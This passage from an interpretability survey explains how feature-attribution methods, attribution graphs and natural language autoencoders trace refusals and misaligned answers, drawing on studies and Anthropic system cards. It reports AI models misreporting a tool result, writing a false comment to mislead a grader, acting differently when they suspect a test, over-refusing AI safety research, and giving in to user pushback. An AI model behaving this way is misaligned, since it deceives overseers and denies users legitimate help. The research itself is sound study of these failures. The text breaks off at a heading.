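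Behavioural studies offer some evidence on whether written moral reasoning affects a model's answer. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) raises the concern that models' moral justifications can be fluent but causally unconnected to their answers. *MoReBench* (2025) tested the connection by replacing a model's reasoning with reasoning written by human experts, which either supported or opposed the action the model had chosen. The content of the reasoning could change the model's choice, and *MoReBench* concludes that written reasoning is moderately faithful in moral cases.

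That result doesn't rule out working backwards. Haiku's 0.8 leads to 4, and a different value might well have led to a different answer, but Haiku wrote 0.8 because the user had suggested 4. Similarly, a model's objection could depend on the reasoning it has written, even if it wrote that reasoning to reach an objection the user expected.

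## Refusals and misaligned answers traced by other feature methods

CRV and CIE-Scorer need an attribution graph for every piece of reasoning they check. Methods that use less compute skip the graph and score each feature separately by how much it contributes to a particular output. They also work on more models, since some open models have publicly available sparse autoencoders but no transcoders to build a graph from.

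### Scoring features one at a time

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input using features, only a few of which are active at once. The input is usually the residual stream *x* at one layer. An encoder matrix *E* and a threshold function *f* set the activations, and the decoder adds up one direction *d*ᵢ for each feature:

*a* = *f*(*E* *x*)

*x̂* = Σ *a*ᵢ *d*ᵢ + bias

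An autoencoder, like a transcoder, is trained for accuracy and sparsity, but it only re-describes the model's activity at one point. Its features show what information is present there, but not how the model computed it.

To find the features that matter for a refusal, researchers choose a measure *m* of the output, such as the score of the first word of the refusal. First-order attribution estimates the effect of every feature on *m* from one run and one backward pass:

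attribution of feature *i* = *a*ᵢ · ∂*m*/∂*a*ᵢ

The gradient ∂*m*/∂*a*ᵢ is the rate at which *m* changes with the feature's activation. Multiplying it by the activation gives how much *m* would fall if the feature were off, provided that the rate stayed constant as the activation fell to zero.

Thresholds break that condition. In the constructed bleach-and-ammonia refusal, the gas feature has an activation of 4.0. Each unit adds 0.75 to "harmful request", and each unit of "harmful request" adds 0.8 to the refusal, so the gas feature's attribution is 4.0 × 0.75 × 0.8, or 2.4. The same calculation for two other parts of the prompt gives:

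| What is removed | Attribution | Actual fall in the refusal's score |
|---|---|---|
| the gas feature | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| the format feature | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| the word "bleach" | 1.6 | 4.0 |

The formula wrongly ranks the format above "bleach", as influence did. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several activation levels, reduces the error but takes more computation.

Even an exact ranking would leave out the route. It would list the gas feature without showing that the two product names activated it.

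### Harm features and refusal features

Two studies applied feature methods to refusals in the same two small chat models, Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The first, *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025), ranked features by attribution for seven categories of harmful request. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in the rankings for every category. The researchers believe these shared features are closely tied to refusing, while the others represent particular harms, such as violence or drugs.

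They then tested whether the refusal features depend on the harm features. Suppressing the harm features had much larger effects than suppressing random ones, averaged over the seven categories:

| Model | Features suppressed | Fall in refusal features | Fall in probability of "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | harm | 48% | 0.71 |
| Gemma | random | 5% | 0.06 |
| Llama | harm | 51% | 0.37 |
| Llama | random | 19% | 0.04 |

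This agrees with the order Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku and adds the random control their test lacked. It doesn't show what the harm features respond to. Yeo and colleagues illustrate the general technique with two requests that differ in one word, one for steps to build a bomb and one for steps to build a cake. The bomb request has both an alarming word and a dangerous aim, and the cake request has neither, so a feature for either property would get a high score. A request for a bath bomb recipe would separate the two because it contains the word but isn't dangerous.

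The position at which researchers read features also limits what they can find. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) looks for refusal features at a single position, where the model is about to respond. According to the paper, this captures the model's commitment to a response rather than earlier features driven by the input. Those earlier features could show whether a word or a fact prompted the refusal.

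A feature can be active on nearly every refusal without helping to cause any. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a feature associated with words like "Sorry" and "Oops" that was active on 97% of refusals. The refusals never contained those words, and strengthening the feature did not make the model open with them. A different feature caused the refusals by writing their opening word, but it contains no information about the request. Scores based on effect will tend to favour such features because they are so close to the output.

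The same researchers searched all 32,768 features for a comparable marker of wrong answers and found none. The features most associated with wrong answers concerned the topic, the phrasing and the format of the attempt. Their autoencoder captured only about half of the variance in the model's activity, so such a marker might exist in the rest.

### Features that stand in for one another

The second study, *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2026), looked for redundancy. It searched for sets of features that account for refusals, meaning that the model refuses with them and complies without them. Across 861 harmful prompts, it found 2,538 such features in Gemma and 110 in Llama. These sets accounted for the refusal on about 33% of the prompts in Gemma and 70% in Llama. Equal numbers of randomly chosen active features accounted for five refusals in Gemma and none in Llama.

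Only some of the features concerned harm or violence. Most responded to programming constructs or punctuation, according to labels that a language model wrote from example texts. The researchers suggest that the example texts may have been unsuitable, or that the features encode general grammatical structure. The labels are too weak to show that refusals depended on surface cues such as punctuation. Three annotators used the labels and example texts to judge which kinds of harm each feature concerned, and their answers matched the prompts that activated it only 13.42% of the time.

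About two-thirds of the features that accounted for the refusals, 1,656 in Gemma and 77 in Llama, were not active on the harmful prompts. Yet without the inactive features, the sets accounted for only 103 refusals instead of about 280 in Gemma, and 372 instead of about 600 in Llama. Prakash and colleagues conclude that these features switch on when others are suppressed and take over their role, which researchers call the hydra effect.

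First-order attribution can't find a dormant feature, because a feature with zero activation gets an attribution score of zero. An attribution graph has no node for it either. If a researcher suppresses a danger feature and the model still refuses, the danger feature may have caused the original refusal, with a dormant feature replacing it during the test.

Some of this redundancy may be a product of the experiment, though. In Llama, 74% of the dormant features switched on at special markers after the active features were removed, and about 97% of those did so at the marker that opens every text. A token in these models can draw only on tokens before it, and nothing comes before that marker, so activity there cannot depend on the user's request. These features are therefore not a second way of recognising danger. Yeo and colleagues excluded this position from their analysis because its activations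 are abnormally large and uninformative. In Gemma, the dormant features switched on across a wider range of tokens, with 16% of the activity at the opening marker.

Prakash and colleagues also strengthened the dormant features at the opening marker while asking Gemma harmless questions. When they asked about the benefits of meditation, a moderate increase led the model to call meditation potentially harmful, and a larger one led it to call meditation illegal and decline to answer. Gemma gave a reason specific to the request, although the objection came from a position that contains no information about the request.

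A different autoencoder might also produce a different list of features. Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features, and they recommend repeating such searches with several autoencoders.

### Two answers to the same prompt

Prompts that differ in wording usually differ in other ways too. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI avoided this problem by comparing different answers to the same prompt. Their first model had been fine-tuned on inaccurate health information and had become misaligned in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. They sampled its replies and collected 35 pairs, each with one misaligned and one acceptable answer.

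Their score measures how much a feature (they say "latent") raises the probability of a whole answer. If *L* is the model's loss on the answer, which is lower when the answer is more probable, the score at one token of the prompt is

*δ*ᵢ = −(*g* · *d*ᵢ) ((*a* − *ā*) · *d*ᵢ)

Here *a* is the model's activity at that token, *ā* is its average over many prompts, *d*ᵢ is the feature's direction and *g* is the gradient of *L* with respect to *a*. This is activation times gradient again, measured from the average instead of from zero. The activity on the prompt is the same for both answers in a pair, so subtracting their scores leaves

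Δ*δ*ᵢ = −((*g* − *g*′) · *d*ᵢ) ((*a* − *ā*) · *d*ᵢ)

where *g*′ is the gradient for the acceptable answer. A feature scores highly if it is unusually active on the prompt and favours the misaligned answer over the other. Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged the scores over the prompt's tokens and over all pairs and kept the top 100 features. The words closest to some of these were "outrage", "murdering", "fraudulent" and "hypocrisy".

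They checked the ranking by steering with each feature and having GPT-5 grade the new replies. These features included more that could increase or reduce misalignment than did the 100 features whose activity differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one. They repeated the procedure, using 148 pairs, on a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, and got a similar result.

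The same feature ranked first in both cases. Steering an aligned model with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, more than any other feature they tested. Its closest words include "screaming" and "unacceptable", the web texts that activate it most are long political arguments, and steering with it makes replies aggressive and incendiary. They named it the "provocative" feature. It seems to represent a tone more than a belief or an aim, so two very different kinds of bad answer can share a cause unrelated to the subject of either.

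The method would suit a request to which a model objects only some of the time. Suppose a manager asks a model to email the staff's sick notes to the whole team, and the model objects in half of its replies. Pairing the replies might put a feature for private medical information at the top of the ranking, or one for an expected objection. But the request's wording and the situation are the same for both replies, so the comparison can't show which of them activated the feature. To find out, a researcher has to change the prompt. Averaging over tokens also discards where the feature was active, which would be a clue.

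Anthropic has tried a similar simplification for long transcripts, training autoencoders on activity averaged over a whole conversation turn. This leaves fewer features to read but likewise loses information about individual words.

### Reading the model's own neurons

Learned features can mislead in ways that the model's own parts cannot. Researchers began using them because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret, but several groups challenged that view in late 2026.

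In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that the field misread the classic evidence for superposition, some of which he helped produce. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He cautions that the figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as a single thing.

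In his account, neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts usually began by detecting one concept and then spread to related ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. If that is typical, a neuron involved in a refusal could respond to spelling in one prompt and meaning in another, and a short label would not show the difference.

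*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion paper, reports tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many "expert" MLPs. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it, but the test was fairly easy because the non-activating passages were random text. A neuron for the names "bleach" and "ammonia" could pass with the inaccurate label "toxic mixture", because random passages rarely contain either name. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

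Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the model's output. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron can still serve unrelated purposes at different times. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the software John the Ripper. A neuron that adds the "I" of an apology might similarly serve refusals with quite different causes, so its effect on the output would not reveal why the model refused.

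*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tested neurons on safety tasks in open models. Neurons chosen without labelled examples generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The advantage over keyword search suggests that the neurons respond to more than particular alarming words, though they could still be responding to subtler cues, such as a style that harmful texts share.

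Shone and Dunlap also compared the neurons of original models with those of fine-tuned versions that had hidden triggers, emergent misalignment or preferences absorbed from another model's output. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. Shone and Dunlap report that fine-tuning reuses functions neurons learned in pretraining, which fits the suggestion by Lindsey and colleagues that safety training connects existing harm concepts to refusals. Most of the methods Shone and Dunlap tested for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge appeared to hide it instead. If so, a wrong answer from such a model would be more like Haiku withholding an answer than like a model not knowing it.

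These audits may overstate how well the tools work. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training a model on a narrow subject leaves strong biases in its activations, which simple tools can read.

The main published challenge so far concerns sparsity. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that Goodfire's sparsity figures come from one model. It measures how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token if the loss is to rise by no more than the same 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share but a larger number. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire's test also left one always-active expert untouched, and with that expert included, its rule keeps about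 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the claim that 90% of poles have one main job.

These totals cover everything a model needs to predict ordinary text, and a single decision may need far fewer neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues traced neuron circuits and found that about 100 neurons were enough on a test of grammatical agreement. They conclude that neuron circuits are as sparse as circuits made of autoencoder features. Refusals might need more neurons, given the thousands of features that Prakash and colleagues found in a small model.

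If neurons do prove readable, researchers could trace a refusal without training a cross-layer transcoder, which can introduce false shortcuts. They would still have to account separately for attention, as in the study of Haiku's wrong answers. It is also unclear how far the results extend beyond open models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether these techniques work on those companies' unpublished architectures, but expects at least some of the techniques to transfer.

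## Attribution graphs in the release audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Companies can also use these techniques on their own models before release. Anthropic did so in February 2026, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes several cases in which its researchers looked inside the model to explain odd behaviour. Anthropic chose the cases, ran the analysis and wrote the account, and outsiders can't repeat the work.

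The researchers had three main tools. They took features from a sparse autoencoder on one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. The activation oracle, an early version of Opus 4.6 with further training, wrote 256 tokens of text about the activity at a single token. For some transcripts, they built attribution graphs using crosscoders instead of cross-layer transcoders. A crosscoder describes the residual stream at several layers with one shared set of features.

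| Behaviour | Attribution graph | Features | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| misreporting a tool's result | yes | yes | yes |
| wavering between two answers | yes | yes | yes |
| replying in the wrong language | no | yes | yes |
| refusing to help with AI safety research | no | yes | yes |
| deferring to governments in local languages | no | no | no |

Both graphs explain why the model wrote a particular number. Anthropic published no graph for the refusals or the deference, the two behaviours that involve values.

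### Graphs of two answers

In one test, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491.

Features for bugs and deception were active in the transcript, so the researchers wanted to know whether the model intended to deceive. The graph suggested a simpler cause. The model had already worked out an answer while reading the problem, where an "ends in 91" feature was active. After it called the tool, an "ends in 92" feature was active on the result. Both features fed into the reply, and the model gave its earlier answer instead of the tool's.

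The deception features activated only after the model wrote 491. On the next token, the oracle's text described an assistant trying to give a subtly wrong answer. When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it wrote doubts such as "are you sure?" Anthropic concludes that the model inserted its own answer without planning to deceive, and then registered that the report was misleading.

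A researcher with only the list of active features could easily have accused the model of lying. But the graph covers only the number the model reported. It doesn't show why the model attended more to its earlier answer than to the tool's result, or why it left out an objection that an honest reply would have included, such as "the tool returned 492, but I get 491". Anthropic also reports no intervention, such as suppressing the earlier answer to see whether the model would then report 492.

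The second graph concerns what Anthropic calls "answer thrashing", which it saw during training but not in ordinary pilot use. In one case, the model kept calculating the area of a triangle as 24 but writing 48. It wrote that a demon must have possessed it, and finally answered 48.

The correct answer was 24, but training had mistakenly rewarded 48. The researchers traced the model's "48" to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model read the problem. 48 also appeared as the standard answer in the oracle's text for one token of the problem. Both findings suggest that the model had memorised the wrong answer, which competed with its calculation.

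Like the altered Haiku's "Chocolate", answering 48 was a habit that training had directly rewarded. Here the model repeatedly and correctly reasoned that 48 was wrong, but still gave it as the answer. A habit of refusing might override reasoning in the same way, so that a model concludes a request is harmless and declines anyway.

A feature for panic and anxiety was active during answer thrashing, but it was also active in many long stretches of reasoning with no sign of distress. A frustration feature was active in some episodes of answer thrashing and when the model got stuck on an integral. The researchers didn't intervene on either feature, so both may have accompanied the thrashing without affecting it.

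### Replies in the wrong language

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One user wrote in English about sitting up at 3 a.m. with a bottle of vodka while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian. A feature for Russia became active on the word "next", well before "vodka", the word most readers would blame. The oracle's text for "next" also mentioned Russian.

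*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In four other transcripts, which ended in Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, the model also represented the language long before using it. The researchers suspected a fault in the training data and found examples with prompts translated into English but responses still in the original language.

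The researchers reached this explanation without an attribution graph, by reading the model's activity, changing one word of the prompt, and searching the training data. The same approach could help explain refusals, where the most alarming word in a request seems the obvious cause but may not be what the model responds to.

### Refusing to help with safety research

Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on reasonable requests for help with AI safety research, each with some background about the user and the project. Claude 4.5 models had refused around 60% of them, and Opus 4.6 refused 14%.

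The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a similar improvement on its own tasks, where Opus 4.6 refused in 26% of interactions and Opus 4.5 in 60%. When the institute gave the models the same tasks with a general research objective instead of a safety one, Opus 4.6 refused less often, so the stated objective must have made the difference. Opus 4.6 also often objected to the research but still completed the task.

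These counts don't show what the model was objecting to. The internal evidence comes from one refusal. When the model refused the request to disguise test prompts, features for harm and deception were active. Anthropic reports that the oracle described a harmful request that required refusal. One description also mentioned malware, which had nothing to do with the request.

Anthropic interprets the features' activity before the reply as the model's view of the request, so it matters when that activity began. Anthropic says it began around the line "so that a model being evaluated can't tell it's being evaluated". Those exact words are in the model's own reasoning, while the user wrote "so the target model can't tell it's being evaluated". Anthropic probably quoted the wrong line, since it states clearly that the features were active on the prompt. But if the activity had begun in the reasoning,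 it would be much weaker evidence about what led to the refusal.

Anthropic attributes such refusals partly to lengthy justification in the request. The published request contains none, so some other part of it must have activated the features, possibly the idea of deceiving a model or a phrase such as "fake user history".

Anthropic published neither a graph nor an intervention for the refusal, so the harm features could be a cause of it or a by-product. A graph that started from the model's decision to decline could have shown which words activated those features and whether the features led to the decision. In the rigged-tool case, deception features were also active, but the graph showed that they did not contribute to the answer.

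The researchers also worried that the model's claim about undermining safety evaluations was an excuse. They found no features for concealment or false excuses at that point, apart from those already active on the request. This is slight evidence that the claim was not an excuse, but a sparse autoencoder may lack the relevant feature.

### Deference that Anthropic measured only from outside

Earlier Claude models answered political questions differently depending on the language. In the local language of a country that restricts political speech, their answers were often closer to the government's position than their English answers, and included less information that contradicted it.

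To measure this, Anthropic asked models the same controversial questions in English and in the local languages of four countries. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each answer from 1 (opposes the government's position) to 10 (fully agrees with it), and the researchers compared some answers by hand to check the grades. The gap between languages was large for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. It was much smaller for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic attributes to targeted training, and slightly larger for Opus 4.6 than for Opus 4.5.

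When asked in Chinese whether Tibet is part of China, Sonnet 4.5 said yes and offered to talk about tourism and culture. Opus 4.6 also mentioned that some Tibetans claim a right to independence.

The facts about Tibet are the same whatever language the question is in. The behavioural scores can't show how the language affects the answer. The model might infer that the user lives in China and adapt its answer to what it expects that person to want. Or it might represent the dispute equally well in both languages, but that knowledge might influence its answer less in Chinese. Sarvam-30B similarly recognised harm in Indian languages but refused less often. Comparing graphs of the English and Chinese answers could help distinguish these explanations. The researcher would need to look for features that were active only in English, since a graph of the Chinese answer would omit them.

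### Objections that depend on suspecting a test

Anthropic did intervene on one internal signal that affects objections. The researchers subtracted the model's activity on a sentence about an ordinary conversation from its activity on a matching sentence about an AI undergoing testing, then inhibited the resulting direction.

In simulated audits, this made Opus 4.6 moderately more likely to cooperate with harmful system prompts and with users who wanted to misuse it. Three other directions related to testing had much smaller effects, as did control directions, such as one from sentences about a train arriving and leaving.

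Some of the model's objections therefore seem to depend on its suspicion that someone is testing it. If so, the model might object less to the same harmful request when the request looks real. Anthropic also suggests a more reassuring explanation, that wondering about a test is part of how the model recognises misuse and would happen with real users too.

### Turning activity into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in May 2026. They present the Russian reply and the rigged tool as findings from using NLAs in the audit of Opus 4.6. The system card's activation oracle therefore appears to be the same tool under another name, and the paper doesn't independently confirm the card's findings.

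An NLA consists of two networks, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives the model's activity *h* at one token and one layer and writes a description of it, in at most about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only that description and tries to recover the original numbers as *ĥ*. Training minimises the average error:

loss = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

The researchers report the quality of the reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

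FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

where *h̄* is the model's average activity. Always guessing that average gives a score of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

Neither copy can do its job at first, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise many passages. They trained the verbaliser to write each summary from the model's activity at the end of the passage, and the reconstructor to recover that activity from the summary. This produced an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for descriptions from which the reconstructor could recover the activity, while continuing to train the reconstructor on the same descriptions. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

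Training could have led the two networks to develop a private code. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

But the descriptions often contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at neighbouring tokens.

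They could check only claims about the text, though. Nobody can look up whether a model regards a request as harmful. The verbaliser might also add inferences, and because it began as a copy of the model, it could share the model's tendency to treat certain phrases as harmful.

Interventions provide a better check. In one experiment, the system prompt offered a reward for even numbers and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always wrote an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions, ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model along the difference between the two outputs. This produced odd answers more often than steering along a random direction did. But the model's response to the reward was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

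### What the descriptions revealed in audits

NLAs have been most useful for finding things that a model represents but doesn't mention. When Claude Mythos Preview broke a rule against using macros in a training task, it added a line to its code stating that it had used none. The NLA described this as a way to mislead whoever was grading the task.

The researchers also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They read descriptions of 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response if any description mentioned an evaluation. They counted more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its text. The website Noqta gives rates of about 16% for tests involving destructive code and 26% for a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% for real conversations whose users had agreed to share them.

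The measure is useful for comparing situations but doesn't show how strongly the model suspects a test. In one scenario, the model openly mentioned a test more often than the NLA detected one, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave NLAs to AI agents that were auditing the altered Haiku. According to Noqta, agents with NLAs identified the planted motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with under 3% for the baselines.

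Agents with NLAs could succeed without searching the altered model's training data, which had been essential in the earlier audits. The NLA's own training text didn't include the documents about the biases, but the NLA started as a copy of the altered model, so it already had some knowledge of those documents. An NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

A sparse autoencoder trained on the same general text didn't reliably help. NLAs helped the agents connect the odd behaviours to their cause, but didn't help them find significantly more of those behaviours. Auditors studying an objection would need help finding its cause, since they can usually see the objection itself.

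An NLA describes what the model represents at one point, but not how the model computed it or what it affects later. In the rigged-tool case, the NLA descriptions suggested that the model had relied on its earlier answer, which the researchers then checked with the attribution graph. They generally recommend using NLAs to form hypotheses first, then testing them with slower methods.

NLAs also take a lot of compute. Training one for Gemma-3 27B with reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. The verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for every token it describes, so reading a whole transcript becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens.

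### Later system cards

Anthropic's announcement *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs as useful tools that "don't speak for themselves". Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 included a section on the model's internal activity that covers features, steering and natural language autoencoders, but not attribution graphs.

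The researchers monitored features for deception, distress and other concerns during training, and again found answer thrashing. They also gave an AI investigator tools for reading features and had it search worrying transcripts for conflicts between the model's activity and its stated reasoning. In one transcript, a user asked the model to describe an image that wasn't there, and the model made up a description. It never mentioned the problem in its reasoning, but a "missing attachment" feature was active. In another, the model gave up a correct claim when the user pushed back, while a "not legitimate" feature was active.

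In both cases, the model seems to have had grounds to object but didn't. Without a graph or an intervention, though, the features show only that the relevant information was probably present, not why it didn't appear in the reply.

When the researchers inhibited three directions related to testing, Opus 4.8 often identified a concern in its reasoning and then went ahead anyway or left the concern out of its reply. The evidence is less clear than for Opus 4.6 because the steering also made the model's writing worse and the control directions had similar but mostly smaller effects.

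The researchers also used an NLA on tens of thousands of training episodes. In about 5% of them, the NLA's descriptions suggested the model was thinking about how someone would grade it, although neither the prompt nor the model's own text mentioned grading. Anthropic doesn't yet trust the method to give precise rates.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) bases its main claim about alignment on an automated audit of the model's behaviour in thousands of simulated scenarios. The model's system card may still contain attribution graphs of individual cases, but the public argument for its safety doesn't rest on them.

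Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as a coding and computer-use agent, without the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds in production. Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security tasks more often than any other model tested, but it also refused malicious requests least often. It may simply be less inclined to object, and no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Refusal rates alone can't show whether the model recognizes harm differently or only declines at a different threshold, but internal evidence could help to explain the result.

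Before the release, METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's API to judge how much it could speed up AI research. METR states that its summary doesn't assess the model's alignment.

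## Testing whether an objection rests on the situation

The table compares nine refusals, wrong answers and other odd replies that researchers have traced to features in several models. Nobody has published an attribution graph for the last two, so the evidence for them consists of individual features.

| Output | Nearest cause found | Intervention | Control prompt | What stayed unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
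| Haiku refuses to advertise cleaning with bleach and ammonia | dangers of mixing the two | suppressing it produced the advertisement | each product alone | whether the pair of names is enough |
| Haiku stops answering a disguised weapons request | making the weapon | amplifying it earlier made a refusal likely | the undisguised request | how attention joined the name to the request |
| Haiku declines to name a paper by Josh Batson | an unfamiliar name | amplifying "known answer" features produced an invented paper | the same question about Andrej Karpathy | what makes a name familiar |
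| Haiku answers wrongly after a harmful statement | "refuse and redirect" | inhibiting it raised accuracy from 48.1% to 93% | the same questions without the statement | which harm features set it off |
| The altered Haiku adds odd reminders | reward-model biases | inhibiting them nearly ended the reminders | short prompts without the dialogue format | whether habits alone would produce some of them |
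| Haiku gives 0.8 as a cosine | the user's suggested answer | inhibiting its features moved the model away from 0.8 | other suggested answers | why the model used the hint |
| Opus 4.6 misreports a tool's result | an answer it had worked out earlier | none reported | none reported | why it did not mention the mismatch |
| Opus 4.6 refuses to disguise test prompts | features for harm and deception | none reported | none reported | whether the features caused the refusal |
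| An OpenAI model gives misaligned answers | a "provocative" tone | steering with it increased misalignment | none, but two answers to each prompt | what in the prompt activated the feature |

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the project, and it apologised and declined. The graph traces this objection to how familiar the name was, rather than to whether Haiku knew any of his papers. Asked about Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. "Known answer" features were weakly active on Karpathy's name and held back the features for being unable to answer. When the researchers inhibited the "known answer" features strongly enough, Haiku declined the Karpathy question too.

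Whether Haiku declined therefore depended on how familiar the name was, not on whether it could give a correct title. Familiarity is still a reasonable guide to what a model knows. In one reply under inhibition, Haiku corrected itself and named a paper that Karpathy did co-write.

Whenever researchers changed the cause they had found, the output changed too. The control prompts are weaker evidence because leaving out ammonia or the harmful statement changes both the wording and the facts, so neither control can show which one the model responded to. The Karpathy question and the cosine problem are easier to interpret because the researchers changed only the suspected cause, a name or a number.

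The causes also differ in kind. The dangers of mixing bleach and ammonia are facts about the world, while "refuse and redirect" and the provocative tone that Dupre la Tour and Mossing found are ways of responding. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that researchers use the word "feature" for single neurons, sparse autoencoder units and circuit nodes, which share only that researchers can intervene on them. A "harm" feature in one study may correspond to several features in another, or to none.

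### From a trace to a conclusion

An invented example helps to show what a trace would have to establish. A letting agency uses a model to keep its safety records. An employee writes, "Nobody tested the smoke alarms at 14 Mill Lane, so fake a record and sign them off as passed." The model declines because, it explains, the inspection never took place. To argue from an attribution graph that the objection rests on the missing inspection, a researcher needs five premises:

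1. The graph of the objection passes through a feature, F.
2. F stands for the false record, not for words that tend to accompany false records.
3. The original model depends on F.
4. This dependence holds when the employee words the request differently.
5. No other path would have produced the objection anyway.

If any of these premises fails, the objection might still rest on the situation. For example, the information about the missing inspection could influence the objection through attention, which the graph doesn't explain. So a failed premise doesn't show that the model was reacting to wording.

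The graph supports the first premise only for the copy of the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares this copy to a model organism, an animal that biologists study in place of another, and notes that an explanation of the copy applies to the original only if the copy is faithful.

### Whether the feature stands for the situation

A researcher might label feature F "false record", but the label could be wrong, because F might instead respond to the word "fake" or to skipped work. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) discusses the similar question of what makes a representation one of cats rather than of cat-shaped things.

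The same paper distinguishes representations of concepts from representations of whole facts, such as Paris being the capital of France. The fact that justifies the objection is that nobody tested the alarms and the record will state that they passed. An employee who writes "We didn't test the alarms at 14 Mill Lane, so book a visit for next week" has missed an inspection but falsified nothing. If F is equally active on that request, it represents skipped work rather than the whole fact.

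Lindsey and colleagues described to Haiku a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, abdominal pain, a headache and abnormal liver results, and asked which other symptom to check for. Haiku suggested visual disturbances, a sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Some of the active features respond most strongly to the word "preeclampsia", although it wasn't in the prompt. When the researchers inhibited the preeclampsia features, Haiku asked about decreased appetite instead.

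For the smoke alarms, a comparable request would be "The van broke down on the way to 14 Mill Lane and we went home. Sign off the smoke alarms as passed." The request doesn't mention a missed inspection, so if F were active, it would be responding to something the model had inferred.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses criteria that Harding proposed in 2023 for deciding whether a system represents a property. One is that the system uses information about the property for its task, and another is that its internal activity can misrepresent the property. The paper rejects the second, arguing that misrepresentation explains nothing on its own.

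The criterion still suggests a useful test. Suppose the employee adds, "Sorry, I was wrong. Our inspector did test them, and they all worked." The alarming words are still in the conversation, but the model's earlier picture of the situation was mistaken. If F represents the situation, it should be inactive, or much weaker, when the model writes its next reply. A feature that only responds to the word "fake" should stay about as active as before.

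### Whether the model depends on the feature

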